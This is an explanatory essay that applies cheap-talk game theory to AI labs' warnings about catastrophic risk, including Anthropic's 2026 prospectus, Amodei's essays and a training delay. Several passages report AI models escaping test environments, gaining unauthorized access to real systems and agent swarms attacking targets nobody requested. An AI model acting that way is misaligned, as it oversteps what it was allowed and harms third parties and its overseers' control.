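# Cheap talk theory and AI labs' public statements about catastrophic risk

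## What is cheap talk, and which statements by AI labs count as it?

In economics and game theory, cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, binds nobody and can't be verified by the listener. Much ordinary speech is cheap talk, such as a job applicant praising her own talents or an adviser telling a president how serious a conflict is. Economists study when a listener can still learn something from a speaker who is known to have a stake in the matter. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) is a short introduction with almost no mathematics.

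AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, are speakers of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, and OpenAI are two of them. They test their models before anyone else sees them, they tell the public that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and they gain or lose depending on how regulators, investors and rivals react. "Catastrophe" has no agreed size. The state law *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. People at the labs often mean something far larger, up to human extinction. The economists had employers and advisers in mind, so treating an AI lab as the speaker applies their general model and is not a finding about labs.

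### The sender–receiver game

The model has two players. The sender, here usually a lab, knows something that the receiver, say a regulator, does not. The receiver has the power to act.

The game begins with a randomly determined state, *t*, which only the sender observes. For AI policy, the sender is the lab and the receiver is the regulator. Let *t* be how strictly the regulator would restrict AI if it knew what the lab knows, from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a ban). The sender then picks a message, *m*, which can take any form, such as a number or an essay. The receiver hears the message, revises its belief about the state and takes an action, *y*, which is the restriction it imposes. Both then receive their payoffs.

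The receiver revises its belief by Bayes' rule, weighting the prior probability of each possible state by how likely the message would be in that state. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. It knows that the lab always raises the alarm about a dangerous model and also raises it about one in four harmless ones. Out of 100 such models, the lab would raise 20 alarms about the 20 dangerous models and another 20 about the 80 harmless ones. Half of the alarms would be real, so a regulator that hears one should raise its estimate from 20 percent to 50 percent. If the lab raised the same alarm about every model, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

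A fall 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare uses the common textbook payoffs. The receiver gets −(*y* − *t*)², so it wants its action *y* to match the state *t*. Because its loss grows with the square of the miss, its best action is its average estimate of *t*. The sender gets −(*y* − *t* − *b*)², where the bias *b* is the gap between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would choose with the same information. For example, if *t* = 0.4 and *b* = −0.1, the lab wants a rule of 0.3, slightly looser than the 0.4 an informed regulator would choose. A regulator that knows nothing about *t* sets the middle value, 0.5, and loses 0.01, while the lab loses 0.04. If the regulator learned the truth and set 0.4, it would lose nothing and the lab would lose only 0.01, so both would gain from the information even though they disagree about the rule.

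The talk is cheap in the exact sense that neither formula contains *m*, but it can still have consequences. Farrell and Rabin think that people who ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk is cheap are making a verbal confusion, because listeners respond to words and their responses affect everyone's payoffs. An essay that frightens investors can cost a lab billions and still be cheap talk, because the loss comes from what investors do once they believe it. A college degree, by contrast, takes time and effort to earn whether or not it impresses any employer. Economists call that kind of communication costly signaling.

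### When costless words inform

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the possibilities with a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco considers the two equally likely. Rayco can give her a demanding or an undemanding job, and it wants to match the job to her ability. Each cell below lists Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
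|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability, interests shared | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low ability, Sally wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

When Sally and Rayco share interests, Rayco can believe what she says about her ability without a diploma or a test, because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too. A low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, so she says that her ability is low and gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 0 she would get by lying. A high-ability Sally also tells the truth and gets 2.

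Suppose the example is the same except that a low-ability Sally would get 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors performance closely. She now claims high ability whatever the truth, so Rayco learns nothing from "I am excellent." Rayco still thinks high and low ability are equally likely, and it expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one, so it offers every applicant the undemanding one. This hurts the high-ability Sally, who gets 0 and can say nothing that would help her. A lab with a safe model would be in her position if every lab called its model safe, whatever it had built.

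Partial conflict lies between these extremes, where Sally wants to seem somewhat better than she is, but not a genius. Sobel and Crawford proved that in such cases, vague statements can be credible when exact ones cannot.

### Equilibrium, and why babbling is always one

A pattern of speaking, believing and acting is an equilibrium if the sender could not do better with another message, the receiver acts sensibly on its beliefs, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how the sender actually speaks. Sally's honesty meets all three conditions when interests are shared. It fails the first in the changed game, because a low-ability Sally would do better by lying.

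Every cheap-talk game has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores whatever the sender says. In the numerical model, the receiver sets 0.5 regardless of the message. Because the sender cannot change the action, it loses nothing by sending the same message in every state or by choosing messages at random. Such messages are unrelated to the state, so the receiver is right to ignore them. If the receiver gets a message that nobody expected, it may keep its old belief and set 0.5 again, because Bayes' rule gives no answer for an event of probability zero.

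A babbling equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything the speaker says, exists even where Sally and Rayco want the same thing and both lose by it. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd in that case, because people who share a language do not treat "my ability is high" as noise. They start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right, but it is a judgment about how people talk that the theory does not supply. The equilibrium conditions show when talk can inform listeners, but don't guarantee that it will. A public that dismisses every lab warning as marketing therefore makes no logical error within the model, and if labs began writing their warnings as marketing because nobody listened, the public would be right to dismiss them.

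It is also wrong to assume that people will share as much as their incentives allow. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task and she gets a payoff of 2. If Rayco doesn't know, it hires her as a manager who will choose the task herself, and she gets 3. There is an equilibrium in which she tells everything, but it requires Rayco to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin reject it as implausible because Sally would decline to answer. An AI lab that regulators consult because of what it alone knows might have the same reason to withhold information.

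### "The risk is high" and "we will slow down"

Labs talk about their plans as well as about facts, and a listener has to judge plans by an extra test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made both kinds of statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, which is a claim about the state of the world. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company, which is a claim about what Anthropic would do.

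Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A statement of intention can also be self-committing, which means that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. For example, "I'm off to Eatery 2" is both when the speaker hopes to dine with the listener. A promise to work hard in the prisoner's dilemma is neither, because each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, yet wants the other to work hard.

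In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. The statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does better by hunting stag too (9 against 8). But it is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits gains if the other hunts stag (8 against 7). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the statement is worthless. Farrell and Rabin accept that his argument has force but still suspect that talking would help a good deal.

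"We will slow down" resembles the hunters' promise at best. The statement is not self-signaling, because a lab that intends to race would also want its rivals to believe it and slow down. It is self-committing only if the lab prefers a slow field to a fast one in which it leads. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 to mean that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which is the stag hunter's preference. A month later the company announced a delay of its own, putting off the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

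Delaying a training run is an act, so it can be a costly signal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there counted the delay among several costly steps, along with moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. But outsiders have mostly Amodei's word that the training would otherwise have begun in November, and to that extent the public's evidence of a delay is cheap talk.

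Conditional promises are even weaker. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, and in the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The condition is a belief held inside the company, so outsiders could not tell whether it had been met.

### How cheap are the labs' statements?

Few public statements by a company fully meet all three conditions, so it makes more sense to ask how closely each one does. Essays, interviews and open letters come closest, and open letters don't commit their signers to anything. Amodei's sentence about the swarm is a typical example. It expresses a worry about what could become possible, so a year without incident would not disprove it. Probability estimates are even harder to disprove. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports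 that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and humanity's survival would not show that estimate to be wrong.

Safety reports are only partly cheap talk. Anthropic publishes a long report on how far its systems pose catastrophic risk. The report describes the company's monitoring and security in ways an insider could contradict, though the public version has a redacted appendix. California law now requires some of this reporting. The law firm DWT explains in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) that under SB 53 developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played. Large developers must also report to a state agency, normally every three months, on risks from using their models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic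 risk. On its face, that covers essays as well as reports, although it is hard to prove a forecast false.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group ARI, notes that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company can also commit itself to very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title through a close reading of the framework, which describes how OpenAI will handle dangerous capabilities. If that reading is right, a law that enforces OpenAI's own promises has little to enforce.

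Sworn testimony and securities filings are the furthest from cheap talk. A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution. Amodei's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, which he still cites as a case for regulation, is also far from cheap talk. The clearest example among filings is the prospectus, or S-1, that Anthropic submitted before selling shares to the public. In it the company wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Companies have to disclose such risks and, unlike with an essay, they can be liable to investors if what they write is false. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator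 has judged its accuracy.

Liability did not obviously make the company more forthcoming. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic usually says and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger. Both can be right, since Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies. Liability can also encourage a company to list more dangers, because an investor who loses money can sue over a danger the company left out, but hardly over one that it listed and that never happened. A long list of things that "could" happen is therefore partly protection against lawsuits.

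Statements within the filing differ as much as the documents do. Mills reports that Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. This statement describes past events, and the owners of those systems are in a position to dispute it. Nobody is in a position to dispute the company's statement that AI could threaten humanity, although both statements carry the same liability.

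## What does an AI lab gain or lose when its warnings are believed?

When nobody can check a warning, a listener has to consider what the speaker gains by giving it. The model represents that interest as the bias *b*. A lab has a reason to understate danger if it wants looser rules than an informed regulator would set (negative *b*), and to exaggerate danger if it wants stricter ones (positive *b*). The larger the bias in either direction, the vaguer a statement must be to be believable.

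People usually suspect an industry of hiding its dangers. In the fall of 2026 many of them suspected AI labs of the opposite.

### The warnings of fall 2026

Anthropic's plan to sell shares came before the warnings. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

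On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on the social platform X. He wrote that both companies were racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives." He also denied that this was a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

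Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

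Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He gave two reasons for alarm: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading lab, then having companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, then attempting a deal with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

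Other executives backed him within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That night the investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

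Others had already raised the alarm when the executives joined in. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported their agreement alongside Coxon's resignation days earlier. President Trump called the talk of danger a hoax. Anthropic's share sale stayed on schedule. *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported on September 14 that a listing in 2026 was still likely. The company published its prospectus on October 26 and went public on November 19. The Associated Press called the sale the biggest on record, and the stock rose 17 percent on the first day. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay.

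### What the warnings might be for

One explanation is that warnings of danger make a lab's technology seem powerful. The communication scholar Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that because AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, companies raising capital for it need people to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history. Saying that the technology could end civilization makes it sound that powerful. This can work without anyone lying, since Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and thinks the warnings help sell the product whether or not the speaker intends it. In the model's terms, the same message conveys both how dangerous the system is and how capable it is, and the lab profits from what it conveys about capability.

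A company can also advertise its caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the labs as using Coxon's post to present themselves as careful market leaders just when they needed new capital. In a sense, Anthropic did need capital. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

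The theory that labs' warnings are advertising fits investors better than customers. An investor may pay for powerful technology that a company can't yet control, but a bank that wants its paperwork done has little use for software that attacks people. The theory also doesn't explain why the labs asked for limits, since the warnings would have worked as advertising without them.

Sacks's charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. The suspicion here is that strict rules would shut out smaller competitors. Suppose that a testing regime costs every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, could easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to close. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the case against Amodei's plan. He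 argues that Amodei wants the government to impose on everyone the tests and audits that Anthropic already runs, and that he wants it while Anthropic is winning the race. A limit on the rate of progress would also tend to keep the companies in their current order. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, Matthew Petti makes a related complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's plans. He blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less transparent.

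Berkowitz suggests a milder version, in which the companies were trying to avoid a crackdown designed by someone else. With Sanders proposing a ban, a lab might ask for moderate rules because it expected severe ones. Its bias would then vary with the size of the danger, whereas the textbook model holds it constant. Imagine a lab that would like a restriction of about 0.3. If an informed regulator would choose 0.1, *b* is +0.2 and the lab would overstate the danger. If the regulator would choose 0.6, *b* is −0.3 and the lab would understate it.

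Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the labs with the cigarette companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a better tactic, which is to talk about harm that hasn't happened yet. When Musk and others called for a moratorium in March 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. None of the executives who signed stopped work. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the labs' language about extinction, and a few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act. He thinks the executives noticed that the story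 worked and didn't need a secret meeting to plan it.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the same objection in September, noting that militaries already use AI to kill people. The objection is serious because a legislature has limited time. But according to ABC News, the problems she considers neglected include uncontrolled hacking by AI systems, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for alarm. In this case, the warning about the future drew attention to something that had just happened.

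The last explanation is that the speakers are frightened. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger said that his employer had no plan, which no marketing department would have written. But most of the people who say such things keep building. The programmer Vitalik Buterin writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that an outsider would naturally wonder whether this is "some kind of death cult." A frightened researcher may keep building, however, out of a coherent belief that a careful company in the lead can use its head start to make the technology safe, and that a less careful company would take its place if it stopped. Buterin dislikes this reasoning and says that in practice it amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing ahead.

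### Reasons to keep quiet

Anthropic's prospectus is a good guide to what a lab might lose from alarm, though a company has its own reasons to list every risk it can think of.

Regulation is the largest risk for a lab whose warnings are believed. A regulator that believed the worst could do what Sanders wants and forbid the product. Even a government that does not believe the warnings can punish the people who give them. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety and its executives' statements could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. Trump had already mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel." A company that kept quiet about the same danger would avoid these risks.

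The risk of lawsuits gives a lab another reason to stay silent. If its system does serious damage, the victims' lawyers will want to show that the lab knew of the danger, and they could use an essay by its chief executive as evidence. The compensation owed could be more than anyone is able to pay. Nolan reports that the filing includes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

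Customers can leave because they fear a product, even if nothing has gone wrong with it. Ortutay quotes the filing's warning that fast progress could outpace the company's safety measures and lead to incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. General opposition to AI is a separate risk, and Gizmodo noted that SpaceX, which also counted on AI for future revenue, did not seem to list it in its own prospectus. Nolan reports one warning about customers who delay or cancel purchases, but it concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so it is poor evidence that talk of extinction reduces sales.

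It is harder to tell whether a lab gains or loses staff when its warnings are believed. The prospectus lists the loss of key employees as a risk, and a warning can cause that loss. Coxon left because he believed what people at the labs say about the danger. Others join Anthropic because they believe the same thing and want to work on the problem. A company that employs many such people would lose some of them if it called the danger imaginary.

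Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. He reads it as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and he thinks it understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. If he is right, the company told investors less than it had told the public six weeks earlier, as we would expect from the motives in this list.

### The interest in staying alive

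The head of an AI lab would die in a human extinction like everyone else, so the lab shares an interest in preventing it with its listeners. Few industries have such an interest in common with the public. Cigarette executives, for example, could avoid the harm from smoking by not smoking the cigarettes they sold.

A small addition to the textbook payoffs shows how far this goes. Suppose that the lab, like the regulator, suffers when the rule *y* misses the state *t*, and let its loss be *w*(*y* − *t*)², where *w* measures how much it cares about getting the rule right. Suppose that each unit of restriction also costs it *c* in profit. It wants the *y* that makes *w*(*y* − *t*)² + *cy* as small as possible. The slope of that expression is 2*w*(*y* − *t*) + *c*, which is zero at *y* = *t* − *c*/2*w*. The lab's bias is therefore

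*b* = −*c*/2*w*.

With *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the bias is −0.1. If the lab cares twice as much about getting the rule right, the bias shrinks to −0.05. If instead the rule also hurts competitors, so that the lab gains 0.3 for each unit while losing 0.2, then *c* is −0.1 and the bias is +0.05, which means the lab wants rules that are slightly too strict. The numbers are invented, but the formula separates two things that the public argument treats as one. Fear of dying raises *w*, which shrinks the bias, but it doesn't change *c*, and the bias disappears only if *c* is zero.

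The common interest is strongest for extinction, which would kill the lab's own staff, and much weaker for the smaller disasters that California's law also calls catastrophic. An attack on a hospital network, for example, could kill fifty people without endangering anyone at the lab. Even when the risk is extinction, the lab's owners face the same death as everyone else but stand to collect a far larger share of the profits, so they may accept a gamble that the public would refuse.

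A lab that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway will think that stopping alone does little to keep its staff alive. Its fear of catastrophe then gives it a reason to want rules for every lab, but little reason to slow down by itself.

Anthropic's legal form, like fear, should raise *w*. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. But profit is still one of the things the company must weigh.

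### Is it a corporate plot?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) calls the stories about advertising, distraction and capture clearly false. His three arguments differ considerably in what they can prove.

Alexander's first argument is that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Hinton left Google to do it, so he is less of an outsider than Alexander suggests.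 The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what the cynical theory predicts.

This is good evidence that the labs did not invent the danger. But it is evidence about the state *t*, and it reveals little about *b*. If academics already believe that the risk is 10 percent, a listener can believe it too without trusting any company. The listener still needs the lab to report what academics can't see, such as how an unreleased model behaved last week, and the survey doesn't help with that. Kayser-Bril says that government documents on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society, and that politicians took up the idea once company executives promoted it. The survey doesn't refute this, because worried professors had been available all along.

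Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His best case is Amodei, who appears in a 62-page record, dated October 27, 2013, of a debate about the risks of superintelligence. Amodei did not work in technology then. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he talked on a podcast about persuading AI developers to cooperate, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. The September 2026 plan is recognizably the same idea.

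Early statements are persuasive because the speaker had nothing to sell. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincerely worried or an opportunist who says whatever is profitable. Suppose also that half of sincere worriers, but only 2 percent of opportunists, would have left a record of voicing worry in 2013. Among 100 executives of each type, 50 worriers and 2 opportunists would have a record, so a listener who finds one should be about 96 percent sure that the worry is real. Other plausible guesses would change the figure, but would still make the listener much more confident.

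The argument is limited, however, because an early record supports only the leader who has it and only the claims he made at the time. Karpf, a critic, believes Amodei but says that he cannot believe Altman or Musk in the same way. Amodei's own record is strongest for 2013, because by 2017 he was working on safety at an AI company and already had a career in the subject. Nobody in 2013 could have said that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which is the sort of claim that influences regulators now.

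People with quite different aims from the chief executive's may also decide what a lab does with its warnings. In a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, when a coalition was proposed in 2017, OpenAI president Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander uses the story to show that Amodei was sincere, but it supports this point equally well.

There are good arguments for the remaining claim, that a plot of this kind would be incredibly dumb. A company that wants customers to trust it with their data does not usually suggest that its product may kill them, and a company that fears regulation does not usually give arguments to a senator who wants a ban. Kayser-Bril himself remarks that the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to explain, always minimized the risk. Some AI firms dismiss the danger, which would be odd if warnings were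 such good business. Amodei's cheerful essay about AI's benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, came out in 2024, when Anthropic was raising money and a frightening essay should have served it better if warnings attracted investors.

The critics can reasonably answer that the warnings cost little money. Berkowitz thought in September that the choice might be "between historic riches and slightly less historic riches," and by late November Anthropic had warned of extinction and completed a record share sale. The sale shows that the warnings were not ruinous, but not that they helped, since nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without them. Serazio's theory also doesn't require a deliberate plot, so the objection that a plot would have been stupid doesn't count against it.

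Sacks's dare is a better test than guesses about cleverness, because meeting it requires something that a pure bid for regulation would not include. The labs have partly met it, without waiting for a law. By late September an OpenAI spokesperson was saying that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic's delay followed in November. Each pause or delay was either short or of unstated length, and Anthropic's came after the company had sold its shares.

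People who call the warnings a plot have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have promoted the story of a paid campaign, though it acknowledges that there are well-funded groups on the other side as well. Sacks is a venture capitalist and advises the president who called the danger a hoax. A listener who discounts what Amodei says because he owns shares should also discount what Sacks says because of his investments.

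### Sincere and still biased

The evidence makes it very likely that Amodei and many of his staff believe what they say about the danger. That alone is not enough reason for listeners to take their advice, because bias in the model is a difference over what to do, and two people can differ over that even if they share every belief about the danger. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, both think that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon wants development to pause and has left the industry, while Hubinger still works at Anthropic. A regulator who agreed with one of them about policy would find the other biased, even though neither is lying.

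Critics usually think a lab's interests differ from its audience's because of money. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also says that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which seems too strong. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself, so real limits on progress would hurt it. Karpf's point about the choice of rules is stronger. He cites the view of Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already hold AI companies liable for harm, which is not among Amodei's three steps. A lab can sincerely want strict rules of one kind and hope to avoid another kind, and a single scale from 0 to 1 can't represent that difference.

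Some of the disagreement between Amodei and his listeners comes from respectable convictions that have nothing to do with money. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone who feels the harm of delay that strongly may want looser rules than a regulator with the same facts. He also fears that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. A regulator who cared less about that race might choose a longer pause.

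### The bias depends on who is listening

The same warning reaches several audiences, and the lab wants something different from each. In September Amodei told the public that self-improving AI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all." In October, according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presented self-improvement as the core of the business plan. The two statements can both be honest, but each emphasizes what its audience would most like, or most need, to hear.

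All of the entries in the table below are inferences from the motives described above, and nobody has measured the size of any of these biases. The first row is the safest guess, because computing commitments of $800 billion suggest that a rule that stopped Anthropic from training new models would be very costly. The direction of the bias is most doubtful for staff.

| Audience | What the lab wants, compared with what an informed listener would choose | Likely effect on what the lab says |
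|---|---|---|
| Regulator, on limits to the lab's own training and on liability | Looser rules (negative *b*) | Plays danger down |
| Regulator, on tests that every developer must pass | Possibly stricter rules, if they burden competitors more (positive *b*) | Plays danger up |
| Investors | A higher share price | Plays up the power of AI and plays down threats to the business |
| Customers | More purchases, sooner | Plays down faults in the product on sale |
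| Staff and recruits | More willingness to join and stay | Stresses the danger of AI in general and the lab's own care |
| Rival labs | More caution than they would choose for themselves | Plays danger up |

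## How precise can a believable statement about risk be?

A lab whose interests differ from a regulator's can often make a rough report of danger believable, but not an exact one. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the lab in effect tells the regulator only which of a few ranges the danger lies in. The ranges become fewer and wider as the bias *b*, the gap between their interests, grows.

The standard worked example keeps the earlier payoffs. The regulator wants its restriction *y* to equal *t*, the lab wants it to equal *t* + *b*, and each loses the square of the difference between *y* and the value it wants. The example also assumes that the regulator knows *b* and, before the lab speaks, considers every value of *t* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first case is a lab with a positive *b*, which is tempted to exaggerate.

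### Why exact honesty unravels

Let *b* be 0.1, and suppose the regulator believes any number the lab reports. A lab that finds *t* = 0.4 wants a restriction of 0.5, so it reports 0.5 and gets it. If the regulator expected this and subtracted 0.1 from every report, the lab would report 0.6. If the regulator subtracted 0.2, the lab would report 0.7. Whatever the regulator subtracts, the lab gains by adding 0.1 more, so exact reporting can't be an equilibrium unless *b* is zero.

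Real advisers do much the same, according to the lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare. An adviser who likes military intervention tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, without mentioning his preference. Likewise, a lab that wanted strict rules for reasons of its own would talk about the danger and leave out its reasons.

Rough language helps because it rules out small exaggerations. If the regulator listens only for "low" and "high", the lab can't overstate the risk by just 0.1. It can exaggerate only by saying "high" instead of "low", which leads to a much stricter restriction that may be stricter than even the lab wants.

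### Where the ranges begin and end

Suppose the lab says "low" when *t* is below some cutoff *x* and "high" when it is above. A regulator that hears "low" knows only that *t* lies between 0 and *x*, so it sets the restriction at the midpoint, *x*/2. If it hears "high", it sets the restriction at (*x* + 1)/2. The lab knows this, so it picks the word that brings the restriction closer to the level it wants, *t* + *b*.

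A lab that finds *t* exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two words. If it preferred "high", so would a lab that found a slightly lower *t*, and that lab would lie. Indifference means that the restriction wanted at the cut, *x* + *b*, lies halfway between the two restrictions on offer:

*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (*x* + 1)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the regulator sets 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A lab that finds 0.25 wants 0.35, which is 0.20 away from 0.15 and 0.30 away from 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". A lab that finds 0.35 wants 0.45 and truthfully says "high". A cut at 0.5 would fail. The regulator would then set 0.25 or 0.75, and a lab that found 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would falsely say "high".

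The lab might also try a third message, such as an essay that fits neither word. The regulator can treat any unexpected message as "low", so the lab gains nothing by sending one. This works only because messages are free to send. An employer, by contrast, can't treat applicants without a degree as if they had one, because people would then skip college to save money.

The same reasoning gives the general rule. Take two neighboring ranges, one from *p* to *q* and the next from *q* to *r*. The regulator sets (*p* + *q*)/2 for the lower range and (*q* + *r*)/2 for the higher one. A lab at the cut *q* is indifferent when

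*q* + *b* = (*p* + 2*q* + *r*)/4, which rearranges to (*r* − *q*) = (*q* − *p*) + 4*b*.

Each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the two ranges had the same length, *q* would lie halfway between the two restrictions, and a lab that wanted *q* + *b* would choose the higher one. To remove the lab's reason to do so, the point halfway between the restrictions has to rise by *b*. With the lower range fixed, the higher restriction must then rise by 2*b*. Because that restriction is the midpoint of its range, the upper end of the range must rise by 4*b*.

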